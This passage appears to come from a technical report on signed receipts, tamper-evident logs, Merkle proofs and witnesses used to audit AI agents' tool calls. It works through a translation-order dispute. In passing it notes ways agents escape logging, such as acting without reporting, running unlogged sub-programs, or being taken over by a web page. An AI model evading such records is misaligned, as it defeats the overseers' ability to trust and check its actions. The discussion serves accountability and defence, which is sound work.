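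A newer system, *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026), moves the signing key out of the agent's process, so an attacker who takes over the agent does not automatically get the key. A separate program passes messages between the agent and its MCP servers and signs a receipt for each call, distinguishing calls that completed from those that failed, those that the server rejected before running them, and those during which the server crashed. On 250 test replies, the system caught 96.7 percent of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 10.2 percent of the sound replies. On 60 replies that followed live tool calls by two open models, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound replies. Those 13 false alarms came from tools with unfamiliar names and from truthful statements that the agent had tried something and failed.

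### Why runtime receipts do not bind a dishonest operator

These systems hide the key from the model, but the operator still controls it. If the company runs the agent, it can sign a receipt for a call that never happened or delete a receipt for an order it regrets. *CATP* (2026), another design for receipts made on the operator's machine, concedes that such a receipt cannot prove that the host was honest or performed the actions in the recorded order.

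A message authentication code (MAC) cannot prove to a judge who created a receipt, because anyone who can check the code can also forge it. Maxwell's system uses digital signatures instead, but the company could still have signed false receipts.

The service can be dishonest too. Maxwell points out that a malicious server can report success for something it did not do, such as a second revision, and so produce a false receipt with a valid signature.

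### A proxy that records permission

A proxy, a separate program between the agent and the service, can also decide which calls to allow. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines Acta, a receipt format for these decisions. The proxy checks each MCP call against a set of rules and signs a receipt that records the tool's name, the time and the decision, which can be to allow the call, deny it, limit its rate or wait for a person's approval. In one of the draft's examples, the proxy refuses to let an agent delete a database because the agent's trust level is too low.

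An Acta receipt can include a hash of the rules. If the company publishes the rules, an auditor can recompute the hash and check whether they allowed the order. The software hashes each file separately and then hashes the list of results, because joining the files before hashing would give "ab" and "c" the same hash as "a" and "bc".

The company could use such a receipt to show an auditor that its proxy approved the translation order. The receipt would not show that the order was sent, because an "allow" decision records "permission, not performance", as Farley puts it. The receipt also leaves out the contract, though it may include a hash of the input or output. A deployment has to issue another receipt after the call to record what happened next.

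An Acta receipt can also cite outside evidence, such as a data administrator's statement that the company has the right to use a file. The proxy writes this part of the receipt, so it could name any authority. Even a signature on the statement proves little if the proxy's operator created the signing key. The reader therefore has to get the administrator's public key from somewhere other than the receipt and establish that a separate organisation controls it. The reader must also get the key that verifies the receipt from elsewhere, because a forger could include a matching key with a false receipt.

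### Who could forge each record

A signed record is strongest as evidence against the party that signed it. The company can hold the service to a receipt that the service signed, but the service cannot prove an order with a receipt that it could have written alone. The four kinds of record therefore help with different disputes:

| Who signs | Who could forge it | "We never ordered it" | "We ordered something else" | "You never delivered" | "You did not do the work" |
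|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's runtime, with a MAC | Company | No | No | No | No |
| A proxy run by the company | Company | Shows only that the company permitted the call | Only with a hash of the input | No | No |
| The service alone | Service | No | The company can hold the service to the input it recorded | No | Fixes the text, not the work |
| Company and service | Both together, or anyone with both keys | Yes | Yes, if the input contains all the terms | Only if the company checks the text before signing | Fixes the text, not the work |

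Because the receipt fixes the text, the service cannot later claim to have sent a different translation. This would help the company if the text lacked legal terms that the contract required, but it would not show whether anyone had revised the translation.

The service may also be unable to obtain the records that would help it. A receipt signed by the company's proxy could count as an admission, but the company holds the receipt and may not hand it over without a court order.

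Most receipt formats keep the signing key on the caller's side. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares seven earlier designs. In six, the signer is the agent, its platform, or a proxy or gateway that the agent's operator normally controls. In the seventh, Signet, the MCP server also signs its response with its own key. In Figuera's alternative, Sello, only the called service signs.

### Duplicate receipts, false times and missing keys

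If the translation service bills by receipt, it could submit the same receipt twice, just as it could reuse a signed order. Under XAIP, recipients should reject any receipt whose signature they have already seen. This stops exact copies, but the service could still do one job and sign ten receipts with slightly different times, so that each has a new signature.

A recipient can also make the opposite error and count two real calls as one. XAIP's signature method always gives the same signature for the same key and message, so two calls produce identical receipts if they have the same input and output, take equally long and finish in the same millisecond. This is unlikely for contracts but possible for a fast tool that handles many identical requests.

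A *nonce*, a random number used only once, would solve both problems. The company would put a new one in each order, and the service would repeat it in the receipt. XAIP and Acta do not require a nonce, though Acta allows one. Mih requires a nonce in every signed request and permits at most one statement of what the service did in response. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) puts a nonce in each human approval, along with the approval's intended recipient and period of validity.

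Rejecting old receipts is a weaker defence and suits only some uses. Farley recommends a 24-hour limit when an agent presents a receipt as current permission, but no limit when an auditor examines past decisions. Otherwise, an auditor who arrived a month later would have to reject every receipt.

The time on a receipt is also only the signer's claim. If a translation was due at 18:00 and the service finished it at 19:00, the service could still write 17:50 on the receipt. A *timestamping authority* can prevent this by signing the receipt's hash together with the current time, which proves that the receipt existed by then. The service could not get a stamp for the finished translation before 19:00. *Compliance Receipts Profile* (Gomes Marques, 2026), a stricter version of Acta, requires such an outside timestamp.

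Old receipts can also become impossible to verify. An XAIP receipt does not record which key signed it, and readers are supposed to look up the signer's current keys. A company could therefore disown its genuine signatures by removing an old key from its website, unless the service has kept a dated copy of the key, as it should for signed requests.

### Hashes that reveal what they hide

Receipts contain hashes partly so that companies can share them without revealing their documents, but this fails when a reader can guess the contents. Suppose a competitor obtains the receipt for the translation and knows that the company uses a standard contract in which only the sale price changes. The competitor can hash the contract with every whole price from 1 to 1,000,000 euros and look for a match. A computer can do this in minutes, and finding a "yes" or "no" answer takes only two guesses.

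The usual remedy is a *salt*, a random value that the software hashes together with the content. A competitor who does not know the salt cannot test guesses about the content. Acta has an optional mode that gives each field a salt of at least 16 bytes, so there are at least 2¹²⁸ possible salts. The company can then prove what one field contains to a judge by revealing its value and salt, while the other fields stay hidden.

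XAIP does not salt its hashes. If the tool's schema allows it, the company could add a random number to the input, and taskHash would then cover that number too. This would prevent others from checking guesses at the contract's text against the hash. It would also make each order unique, so the number would serve as a nonce. Guesses at the translation could still be checked against its own hash.

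### Drafts, not standards

XAIP, Acta and the proposals by Mih, Schrock and Gomes Marques are Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after at most six months unless the author renews it. The IETF's public tracker lists xkumakichi's draft as an individual document with no publication route assigned, and the July revision expires on 3 January 2027. The tracker gave Farley's June revision the same status, but an August revision has replaced it and expires on 2 March 2027. Schrock's draft is labelled "Standards Track", which is the author's aim and not an IETF decision.

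Farley lists implementations for several popular agent frameworks and reports that they total more than 10,000 downloads a month, a tiny fraction of the downloads of MCP's own software kits.

The formats are also changing quickly. XAIP went through four versions between 22 May and 2 July 2026, and some receipts from earlier software fail under the current rules. Acta has two layouts in use, and a verifier that applies one layout's rules to the other will reject genuine receipts. A company that may need its receipts in a dispute years later should therefore store the specification and a working verifier with them.

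## Logs that reveal tampering, and events that are never logged

Even if receipts are signed, the company can delete the one for an order it regrets, and the rest will still be valid. A *tamper-evident log* links its entries so that changing or removing one leaves a visible break. The operator can still alter the file, but if the log is well designed, others can detect the change.

### A chain of three entries

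Suppose the company's software logs three events on the afternoon of the order:

- *e*₁: the agent asks the translation service for a price
- *e*₂: the agent orders the translation for 200 euros
- *e*₃: the agent receives the text

In a *hash chain*, the software computes a link for each entry from the entry itself and the previous link. The sign ‖ means joining two strings, and *ℓ*₀ is a fixed starting value:

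*ℓ*₁ = *H*(*e*₁ ‖ *ℓ*₀)
*ℓ*₂ = *H*(*e*₂ ‖ *ℓ*₁)
*ℓ*₃ = *H*(*e*₃ ‖ *ℓ*₂)

Someone at the company later changes 200 to 20 in *e*₂. An auditor who recomputes the links finds that *ℓ*₂ is the first one that doesn't match its stored value. If the person who changed the entry also replaced *ℓ*₂, the first mismatch is at *ℓ*₃.

The editor can also replace *ℓ*₃, which makes the whole chain consistent again. Signing the links does not prevent this, because the company has the key and can sign the new ones. If the company wants to claim that the text never came, it can more easily delete *e*₃, since the first two entries still form a valid chain with their original links and signatures. An auditor can detect either change only with a copy of *ℓ*₃ that left the company's control before the change.

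Nguyen and Husain found that the check on their own system's log, ATI, missed entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. Each entry records the agent that made the request, the model that acted, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's inputs, and the organisation signs it. The check did detect forged signatures and changes to any of these fields, and it identified the affected entry. They also acknowledge that anyone with the organisation's key could build a different, valid history. Adding an entry took only about 24 microseconds, so speed does not explain the missing protection.

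### Checkpoints outside the operator's reach

*CATP* keeps a hash chain of the decisions that a permission check makes about a coding agent's actions. Its software can also prepare a *checkpoint*, a short summary of all the entries so far, for an outside party to keep. In one test, the log had 600 entries and an auditor held a checkpoint taken after entry 400:

| Log shown to the auditor | Check of the chain alone | Check against the checkpoint |
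|---|---|---|
| All 600 entries | Passes | Passes |
| Only the first 550 | Passes | Passes |
| Only the first 350 | Passes | Fails |
| All 600, with entry 100 altered | Fails | Fails |

The last 200 entries had no protection against deletion. More frequent checkpoints leave fewer entries unprotected. Each checkpoint takes less than 200 bytes however long the log is, though preparing one took about 0.2 seconds for 1,000 entries and 1.1 seconds for 50,000. The released software does not send checkpoints anywhere, so the company would have to arrange for someone to receive them. If the sending fails for a day, that day's entries stay unprotected, and a dispute about a recent order may involve those entries.

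### A receipt that contradicts its log

*CATP* can issue a signed receipt for a log entry after the event by copying fields from it. An auditor then receives the receipt and an extract from the log. In the September 2026 tests, an early version of the verifier checked the signature, the extract and the chain, but did not compare five of the copied fields with the original entry.

The tests included receipts that had valid signatures but contradicted the log entries they cited. The verifier accepted contradictions in the decision, the tool, the time, the stated reason and the rule that applied, and it gave the right answer in only 8 of 13 cases. It was right in all 13 once it compared those five fields with the log. An outsider could not have exploited the fault without the signing key, but a dishonest operator, who has the key, could have shown an auditor a false receipt citing a genuine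 log.

Another fault remained after the correction. The part of *CATP* that connects to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, joins a command's arguments with spaces before hashing them. A command with the single argument "a b" therefore produced the same record and hash as a command with the two arguments "a" and "b", although the first printed "a b" and the second printed "ab". The test used artificial inputs, and *CATP* does not claim that the current Codex can send them. No check of the log can tell two such commands apart, because the software drops the difference before it writes the entry.

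The permission check and the log together added about 85 milliseconds to each action, and verifying a receipt took about 174 milliseconds. The added delay is far longer than ATI's, partly because *CATP* forces its records to disk before it allows the action.

### Proving one entry out of eight

A hash chain is also an inefficient way to prove a single entry. If the service shows a judge one order from a log of millions, the judge must work through every later entry to reach the latest link, whereas a *Merkle tree* would require only a few hashes.

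In a log with eight entries, *e*₁ to *e*₈, the software hashes each entry to get *h*₁ to *h*₈. It then hashes neighbouring pairs to get *h*₁₋₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), and so on. It hashes those results in pairs to get *h*₁₋₄ and *h*₅₋₈, and finally computes the *root*, *R*₈ = *H*(*h*₁₋₄ ‖ *h*₅₋₈).

To prove that the company's order is entry 3, the service gives the judge *e*₃ and three hashes: *h*₄, *h*₁₋₂ and *h*₅₋₈. The judge computes:

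1. *h*₃ = *H*(*e*₃)
2. *h*₃₋₄ = *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)
3. *h*₁₋₄ = *H*(*h*₁₋₂ ‖ *h*₃₋₄)
4. *R*₈ = *H*(*h*₁₋₄ ‖ *h*₅₋₈)

If the result equals a root that the judge already trusts, the order is in the log at that position. This is an *inclusion proof*. The judge does not see the other seven entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 16 entries needs four hashes. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested a prototype on a log of 80 million events. Its proof that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

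The tree of hashes in Zhang's PunkGo is a Merkle tree. At 10,000 entries a proof consists of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. In one test, Zhang bypassed the software and edited the third of five entries directly in the database, and the proof for that entry then failed against the original root. The median time to record an action was at most about 1.3 milliseconds, and the system handled around 400 actions a second, which is plenty for one person's agent. But producing a proof took 19 milliseconds at 10,000 entries because the software first loads every hash in the log, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries.

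### Witnesses to a single history

A root fixes the log's contents at one moment. As the log grows, its operator must also show that each new version contains the whole of the old one. Suppose the company saved the root when the log had six entries, *R*₆ = *H*(*h*₁₋₄ ‖ *h*₅₋₆). Two more entries arrive. The operator now sends *h*₁₋₄, *h*₅₋₆ and *h*₇₋₈, and the company computes both roots from them:

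*R*₆ = *H*(*h*₁₋₄ ‖ *h*₅₋₆)
*R*₈ = *H*(*h*₁₋₄ ‖ *H*(*h*₅₋₆ ‖ *h*₇₋₈))

If both match, the first six entries are unchanged. This is a *consistency proof*, which also grows by only a few hashes each time the log doubles in length.

A dishonest operator can get around both kinds of proof by keeping two logs. The translation service could show the company a log that includes the company's complaint about the missing revision, and show the judge a log that omits it. The proofs for each log would succeed. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), the operator must then keep showing each party its own version forever, because neither version can become an extension of the other. If the service signs each root, two conflicting roots prove its dishonesty, unless it can claim that someone stole its key. But the company and the judge have to compare the roots they received to find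 the conflict.

*Witnesses* make that comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last size and root it approved. When the operator presents a new root, the witness demands a consistency proof from the old root and signs only if the proof holds. An honest witness therefore never signs two conflicting histories. In case some witnesses are dishonest, readers can require signatures from *k* out of *n* witnesses. Any two sets of signers then share at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses. With four out of five, the operator would need three dishonest witnesses to show two people different histories.

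Crosby and Wallach get a similar result from auditors who exchange roots. Clients immediately pass on each root they receive, and at least one honest auditor uses it to demand a consistency proof. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log is not tamper-evident if its operator knows that nobody will check a particular root. Customers who share a log could divide the work, each auditing its own entries and occasionally exchanging roots with the others. But the translation service's customers have no obvious reason to know one another, so outside witnesses would suit this case better.

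A witness checks that the operator has not changed entries after logging them, but not whether the entries are true, so it would still sign a log full of invented orders.

### A formal definition of agent non-repudiation

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, state precisely what a log of an agent's actions should achieve. They mainly want to stop researchers from inventing experimental results, but they apply the same idea to agents. Their definition begins with a rule *D* that designates which actions the log must cover, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the creation of sub-agents. For every action *x*ₖ that the agent executes and that *D* designates, the log must contain an entry *e*ₖ that binds:

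- the identity *α*ₖ of the agent that acted;
- the content (*ι*ₖ, *ω*ₖ), meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time;
- the action's position in the order of the session.

After the session, nobody, including the agent and its operator, may be able to deny or alter any of the three without a verifier rejecting the log and locating the altered entry. The purchasing agent's order would thus stay tied to that agent, to the text and price it sent, and to its place after the price quote. If the agent used sub-agents, each entry would also identify the top-level agent they belonged to.

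The definition also requires completeness, since it covers every designated action. Keita and Homan say that completeness holds "by construction" if no designated action can take effect until the software has committed its log entry. Instructing an agent to log its own actions does not meet this condition, because a bug or a dishonest operator could prevent the entry from being written.

A single entry cannot meet all these demands. The software can log the input before a call, but it has to add the output afterwards, and a crash between the two steps leaves a call with no recorded result. *CATP*'s tests with Codex showed a similar gap without any crash. In the one case where *CATP* allowed a file edit, Codex sent a notice before the edit but no event after it, so the log contained the permission but not the outcome.

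Keita and Homan's own system, K-Veritas, gives the signing key to an outside service, which receives only hashes. The service signs a starting record that contains *D*, and it signs the final link of a hash chain when the session closes. After that, the company could not rewrite the session or cut off its end. But in the construction they describe, the service signs nothing in between, so an operator with full control of its machine could rebuild the chain before requesting the closing signature. Keita and Homan concede that a tampered operating system can defeat their software when it records experiments, and the agent version has the same weakness. Sending links to the service during the session would leave less time for such changes.

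### Entries missing from an answer

Suppose a judge asks the translation service for all the company's orders in May. The service returns nine, each with a valid inclusion proof. An inclusion proof shows only that a particular entry is in the log, so the nine proofs would not reveal whether there was a tenth order.

The service could sign a statement that these nine entries are all the company's orders in the log with root *R*. Anyone who later produces a tenth order with an inclusion proof for *R* can then prove that the service signed a false statement. Signing takes little effort and is worth asking for, but it works only if someone other than the service has kept the tenth entry.

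Crosby and Wallach found a way to check that the answer is complete. In the log of eight entries, suppose that entries 3 and 6 are the company's orders and are labelled as such. Each hash higher up the tree is labelled if either of the two hashes directly below it is, and the labels are included in what is hashed. To list the company's orders, the service returns *e*₃ and *e*₆, plus the unlabelled hashes *h*₄, *h*₅, *h*₁₋₂ and *h*₇₋₈. The judge recomputes the root and sees that no omitted part of the tree is labelled, so there is no third order. A label can also be a number. If each hash is labelled with the highest price below it, the judge can ask for every order above 10,000 euros and check that none is missing.

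The log's designers have to choose the labels at the start, and the method relies on entries being labelled correctly. A service that wanted to hide the tenth order could file it under another customer's name. The company can prevent this by demanding proof of the labelled entry when it places the order, which is much easier than searching for the entry a year later.

*Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* offers a comparable guarantee for logs that people search by name. Each search result comes with a proof that it contains all the values stored under that name and no others. The log's operator can still show different logs to different users, so the judge needs a root that witnesses have signed, or some other way to compare roots.

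The judge's expert can also download the whole log, which requires no labels. The expert recomputes the root from the complete set of entries and reads through them. Most firms can manage the log's size, but not the confidentiality problem, because the log also covers other customers' contracts. If the service logs only hashes to protect those customers, the expert can confirm that the set is complete but may not be able to tell which entries belong to the company.

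Using several logs guards against an operator that refuses or loses an entry. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that gathers proofs from one or more logs of agents' actions and combines them in a signed statement. However, the server's inclusion and consistency proofs do not show that a search was exhaustive. Extra logs can make an exhaustive search harder to prove, since a party with something to hide can use a log that nobody thinks to search. The company and the service would need to agree in their contract on a short list of logs that count.

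### Actions that never reach the log

Even proof that nobody altered a log covers only the events entered in it. With PunkGo, the agent does the work itself and then reports it, and PunkGo checks the form of the report but not its truth. An agent that acts without reporting leaves no entry. Zhang's completeness guarantee covers only submitted actions that are within the agent's permissions and budget. In a test with 20 submitted actions, PunkGo recorded the 15 permitted ones and kept no trace of the five it refused. Zhang chose this deliberately and says that a deployment could also log refusals. Refusals may matter a great deal to an investigation, because a burst of them can be the first sign that a web page has taken over an agent.

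Matching both sides' records can reveal events that one side never logged. Every call has a sender and a recipient, so an order missing from the company's log should still appear in the service's. The two logs alone don't show which side is lying, but signatures and completeness proofs can. If the service holds an order signed with the company's key, and the company's witnessed log provably contains no such order, the service can prove that the company's log is incomplete. In the same way, the company can use a signed reply to expose a gap in the service's log. Numbering the orders between the two parties also helps. If the service holds orders 1, 2 and 4, its operator can see that order 3 is missing and ask about it.

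Matching the two parties' logs is the most convincing remedy for calls between parties with opposed interests, because each holds evidence against the other. It fails if they collude, and it cannot show whether a message was lost or suppressed. It also requires somebody to do the matching, and few systems are ready for that. In ATI's simulation, all eight organisations wrote to one shared log. Nguyen and Husain say that a real deployment would keep a separate log for each organisation, but they did not build a way to compare them.

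The other remedy is to force every action through a single gateway that writes the log entry first. The company would block the agent's other network connections and give the keys for calling outside services to the gateway instead of the agent. *CATP* does part of this. In eight tests with real versions of Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, none of the actions it denied took place. It also blocked actions when it could not write to its log. That is right for preserving evidence, but it means a full disk can stop the company's agents from working.

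A gateway records only the requests that pass through it. If an agent wrote a small program and asked permission to run it, the log would show the command that started the program but not the calls the program made. Blocking the network prevents such unlogged calls to other firms, but the operator can still avoid the log by running another agent on another machine with a second set of keys.

The recipient can help close this last gap by refusing orders that are not in a log. In Malkapuram and colleagues' design, an agent that receives a request first checks inclusion proofs for the earlier actions in the chain and stops if one is missing. If the company and the service had agreed on this rule, the service would not have translated an unlogged order. The rule also makes each call depend on the log, which must accept an entry and produce a proof before the call can proceed.

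The rule is much less effective for the service's work after the order, because nobody outside needs to see a log entry before the second revision can take place. The service can leave the entry out or write a false one, and every proof about the log will still succeed.

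## Receipts issued by the called service and published

Most of what companies know about their agents' actions comes from records made on the agents' side. Products such as LangSmith and Langfuse, for example, collect traces from inside the agent's process. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera objects that the same code that misbehaves also writes the trace, and that an operator with something to hide can edit the trace before the agent's owner reads it. Figuera wants the called service to sign the record instead, because the service receives the request directly and is outside the operator's control.

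Figuera compares this to notaries and Apple's Find My network. An AirTag has no internet connection, so passing iPhones report its position in messages that only the tag's owner can decrypt. In Sello, Figuera's protocol, the agent corresponds to the tag and the services to the phones.

Comparing the service to a notary suits some disputes better than others. Suppose the company rents its purchasing agent from a software firm, and the firm reports one translation order when the agent placed three. The translation service has no reason to hide the other two, so its receipts are good evidence. But if the company complains that the second revision never took place, the service is the accused party. Unlike a notary, it has a stake in the contract because it stands to receive 200 euros.

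### How Sello works

The company has a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can encrypt a text with the public key, but only the company's private key can decrypt it. The service has its own signing key.

1. An authorization server issues the agent an access token *T*. The token contains the company's public encryption key and can list the logs to use. The server signs all of this.
2. The agent presents *T* with its order. The service checks the server's signature and takes the encryption key from the token.
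3. The service does the work or refuses it.
4. It writes a receipt body *b* with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the outcome and the time.
5. It encrypts the body: *C* = Enc_company(*b*).
6. It writes a readable header *h*, which contains an identifier for its signing key, the log's address and a search reference *r* = *H*(*T*). It then signs the header and the encrypted body: *σ* = Sign_service(*h* ‖ *C*).
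7. It sends *h*, *C* and *σ* to a public log, which returns an inclusion proof.

To find out what the agent did, the company computes *r* from its own copy of the token and asks each log it trusts for matching entries. For each entry, it checks that the header gives the right log address and verifies the inclusion proof against a root that witnesses have signed. It then looks up the service's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts *C*. If any step fails, the receipt is invalid.

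The signed token contains the encryption key so that the agent cannot substitute another. Otherwise, a web page that had taken over the agent could make it supply an attacker's key, and the company could not read its own receipts. This protection fails if the software firm also runs the authorization server, because the firm could then issue tokens containing its own key.

The search requires an exact copy of every token. Tokens often expire quickly, and token exchange creates new ones for sub-agents. If the operator withholds a token, the company can find that token's receipts only by downloading the whole log and trying its own private key on every entry.

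Because the hashes are encrypted, a competitor who reads the log cannot test guesses about the contract against them. But encryption makes the receipt harder to use in court. The service signed *C*, not *b*, so a judge needs proof that *C* decrypts to what the company claims. The company could hand over its private key, which would expose all its other receipts, or reveal only the one-time key for this receipt. Sello's procedure ends when the company has read the receipt, so it doesn't cover either option.

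### Size and speed

A receipt body takes 234 bytes, and encryption adds 48. With the header and signature, the envelope is 467 bytes. This size doesn't depend on the length of the contract, because the receipt contains only hashes of the texts.

Figuera timed the software on an Apple M2 laptop, with 1,000 receipts in each of ten runs. The median time was about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to verify one. In a typical run, one receipt in a hundred took longer than about 1.5 milliseconds to create. Checking 100,000 receipts in a batch would take about 32 seconds of processor time.

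These figures exclude network delay because the log was a simulation inside the same program. Sello's reference log is Rekor, a public log for software signatures that the Sigstore project runs. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new version processes entries in batches and takes a few seconds to respond. Figuera suggests that the service reply to the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. This keeps calls fast, but the agent gets its translation before anyone can check that the service published a receipt.

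The new Rekor also fits Sello poorly because Sigstore removed the search index, the signed timestamps and the entry type for COSE, the signature format that Sello uses. Sigstore plans a separate search service. The old version of Rekor still runs, but Sigstore will eventually close it to new entries. Sello would probably need a log built for receipts. The IETF has published a general design for logs of signed statements. *Cedulon* (2026), an IETF draft on agents' payments, cites this design as RFC 9943 and offers it as an option.

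### When a signer blames a thief

Suppose the company shows a judge a receipt containing the hash of a poor translation, and the service replies that a thief stole its key and made the receipt. The signature alone cannot disprove this. Zou and colleagues keep each agent's key in a protected core of the system, so a signer can deny a signature only by claiming that the core was compromised. A judge can weigh that claim against how well the key was protected, since theft is more believable for a key in an ordinary file than for one in secure hardware.

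After a key is stolen, the registry lists it as revoked from a stated time. Sello treats a receipt made with that key as valid only if the log accepted it before that time (*t*(log) < *t*(revoked)). Receipts logged earlier stay valid because a service could otherwise destroy the evidence against it by reporting a theft. Sello ignores the date in the receipt because a thief could backdate it.

For example, suppose a thief copies the service's key on 7 May, and the service discovers this and revokes the key on 10 May:

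| Receipt | Date in the receipt | Log's date | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, for the company's translation | 4 May | 4 May | Yes |
| Forged before the revocation | 3 May | 8 May | Yes |
| Genuine, for another customer | 9 May | 9 May | Yes |
| Genuine, but logged late | 9 May | 11 May | No |
| Forged after the revocation | 3 May | 12 May | No |

The rule cannot distinguish the forgery of 8 May from the genuine receipt of 9 May. Backdating the revocation to 7 May would invalidate both. Figuera accepts losing the genuine receipt because the only alternative offered is a new key for every call, which has its own drawbacks. Customers may also use a copy of the registry that is up to 24 hours old, so some could still accept a new forgery for up to a day after the revocation.

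The service can also still use the stolen-key excuse if it can choose the revocation date. It could disown the genuine receipt of 4 May by claiming that the key was stolen on 3 May. The registry operator would have to refuse backdated revocations, or at least publish when each one was reported.

Publishing receipts lets the service detect the theft of its key early. Its key identifier is readable in every receipt's header, so its software can watch the log for receipts the service did not issue. If the service left a receipt unchallenged in a public log for months, it would have trouble persuading a judge that a thief had made it.

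Figuera believes that no existing log or agent receipt protocol ties revocation to log time. However, Sigstore already recommends having an outside authority timestamp each signature, which similarly shows that the signature existed before a key was revoked. The software in NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* requires such an authority when using the new Rekor, which no longer supplies signed times. A private timestamp is weaker than a log entry in one respect, because a thief could have forgeries stamped before the revocation and hide them until later, leaving the service no chance to object in the meantime.

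### False and repeated receipts

Sello protects the company from its operator only if the service is honest. If the software firm and the translation service collude, they can publish a receipt for work that nobody did and share the payment. Figuera proposes comparing receipts from several services. For example, if the agent really ordered the translation, the company's document store should have a receipt for opening the contract. This makes fraud harder but not impossible, and many calls involve only one service.

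The service can also invent an order without an accomplice. A Sello receipt contains nothing that the agent signed. Once the agent has presented an ordinary bearer token, the service has a copy and can publish receipts for orders that the agent never placed. These receipts would all pass the company's checks. Having the agent sign each request would close this gap, and the service could put the signed request's hash in the receipt's optional fields.

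A service can also issue two receipts for the same job, and they will look different because each encryption uses fresh randomness. Sello therefore treats two receipts as one event if they share the same signing key, token reference, type of action, input hash, output hash and time to the second. If the service dates one receipt 15:20:07 and the other 15:20:08, the rule counts two translations. It also counts only one call when an agent asks for an exchange rate three times in the same second and gets the same answer each time. A nonce in each order would prevent both errors here too.

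### What the public log reveals

The header has to be readable for the search to work, so a competitor can count the translation service's receipts and estimate how much business it does. If the agent uses one token at several services, the token reference also lets anyone see that the same unnamed customer bought a translation and, an hour later, called a service that files merger documents. The translation service knows the customer's name, so it can attach that name to the whole series of calls.

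Using a separate token for each service would break this link but give the company more tokens to keep. Figuera suggests private information retrieval, a technique for searching a database without revealing the query to its operator. That would hide the company's searches, but the headers would still be public.

Sello has no recovery procedure, so a company that loses its private key can never read its past receipts again. A company could also delete the key on purpose and tell a judge that it was lost. Anyone who steals the key can read every receipt encrypted to it, and the company cannot withdraw those receipts because the log is append-only. Figuera proposes that services could also encrypt receipts to a regulator's key. Encrypting them to a key held by the company's lawyer would likewise protect against loss, but would give thieves a second key to steal.

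### Why services do not sign

Figuera writes that services "wouldn't" issue Sello receipts in 2026, and the paper, dated 30 May, puts adoption at zero. That does not appear to have changed. Sello's Python package reached version 0.1.13 on 16 June, and its quickstart example uses a mock calendar and a log on the developer's own computer.

The package lets a developer add receipts to a tool with a few lines of code, so technical effort is probably not the main obstacle. A service that signs receipts must protect a key, publishes information about its business, and gives its customers evidence they can use against it. A proxy on the caller's side needs no cooperation from the service, which may be why newer systems such as Maxwell's still put the signing key there.

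Services have more reason to sign when a receipt is part of getting paid. AP2 requires a merchant to return a Checkout Receipt whether it accepts or rejects an order. Signing is optional in x402, the standard for paying web services in cryptocurrency. Under x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* extension, a server signs its price before payment and sends a signed receipt with each successful reply. Customers can attach the receipt to a review to show that they bought the service.

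| | Sello | AP2 Checkout Receipt | x402 receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the service sign? | No | Yes, under the protocol | No |
| What the signature covers | Hashes of input and output, outcome | Hash of the mandate, outcome | Web address, payer, payment network |
| Who receives it | The owner, through a public log | The agent | The client |
| Who supplies the time | The log | The service | The service |

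The payment receipts contain less than Sello's. With an AP2 receipt, the company can prove that the service accepted an order on particular terms, but not which text it delivered. An x402 receipt doesn't include the amount or a hash of the order or the translation. If the service quoted 20 euros and 200 euros at the same web address, a receipt could match either offer, unless it included the optional reference to the blockchain payment. Neither protocol's receipt has an independent timestamp, so someone who stole the signing key could backdate a receipt.

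In October 2026 the start-up Action State released tools that require less from the service. *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the buyer and the provider each keep a signed history of their dealings, and a free public witness confirms that a summary of the history existed by a certain time. A buyer can benefit even if the provider does not install the software, but if the provider signs nothing, the history is only the buyer's account of what happened.

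Another weakness of optional receipts is that a verifier can accept evidence when a receipt is missing. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tests a design in which the receiving organisation signs a receipt for each message it admits. The tests included 1,600 checks of evidence with missing, altered or mismatched parts. The verifier accepted 100 of these, all with a missing receipt and all in a mode that made receipts optional. As long as most services issue no receipts, a company must either accept their absence or choose from few services.

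### What could persuade them

Current rules put the duty to keep records on parties other than the called service. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk AI systems and makes the organisations that deploy them keep logs for six months. Figuera hopes that regulators will adopt a format like Sello's under the Act, but a company can keep such logs itself, without a signature from the services its agents call. Neely (2026) reports in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that an Australian parliamentary committee recommended on 24 November 2026 that the law be able to hold people and companies accountable for tasks they give to agents. Such a law would give callers a reason to ask for receipts, but it would not oblige services to provide them.

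Insurers could offer lower premiums to companies whose suppliers sign receipts, but they would first need claims data showing that receipts reduce losses. Little such data can exist while so few services issue receipts.

Contracts are a more likely route, because a buyer can act without waiting for a regulator or an insurer. The company could agree to pay the 200 euros only after it finds a valid receipt in an agreed log. Figuera describes a similar arrangement for payment systems, in which only services that issue receipts are paid. A small customer would probably have to accept the translation service's standard terms, but a bank that buys thousands of translations a month could insist on receipts. Once the service had built receipts into its software for the bank, it could offer them to everyone else at little extra cost, though this would also give every customer evidence to use in a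 complaint.

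## Auditing by replay, and why agents resist it

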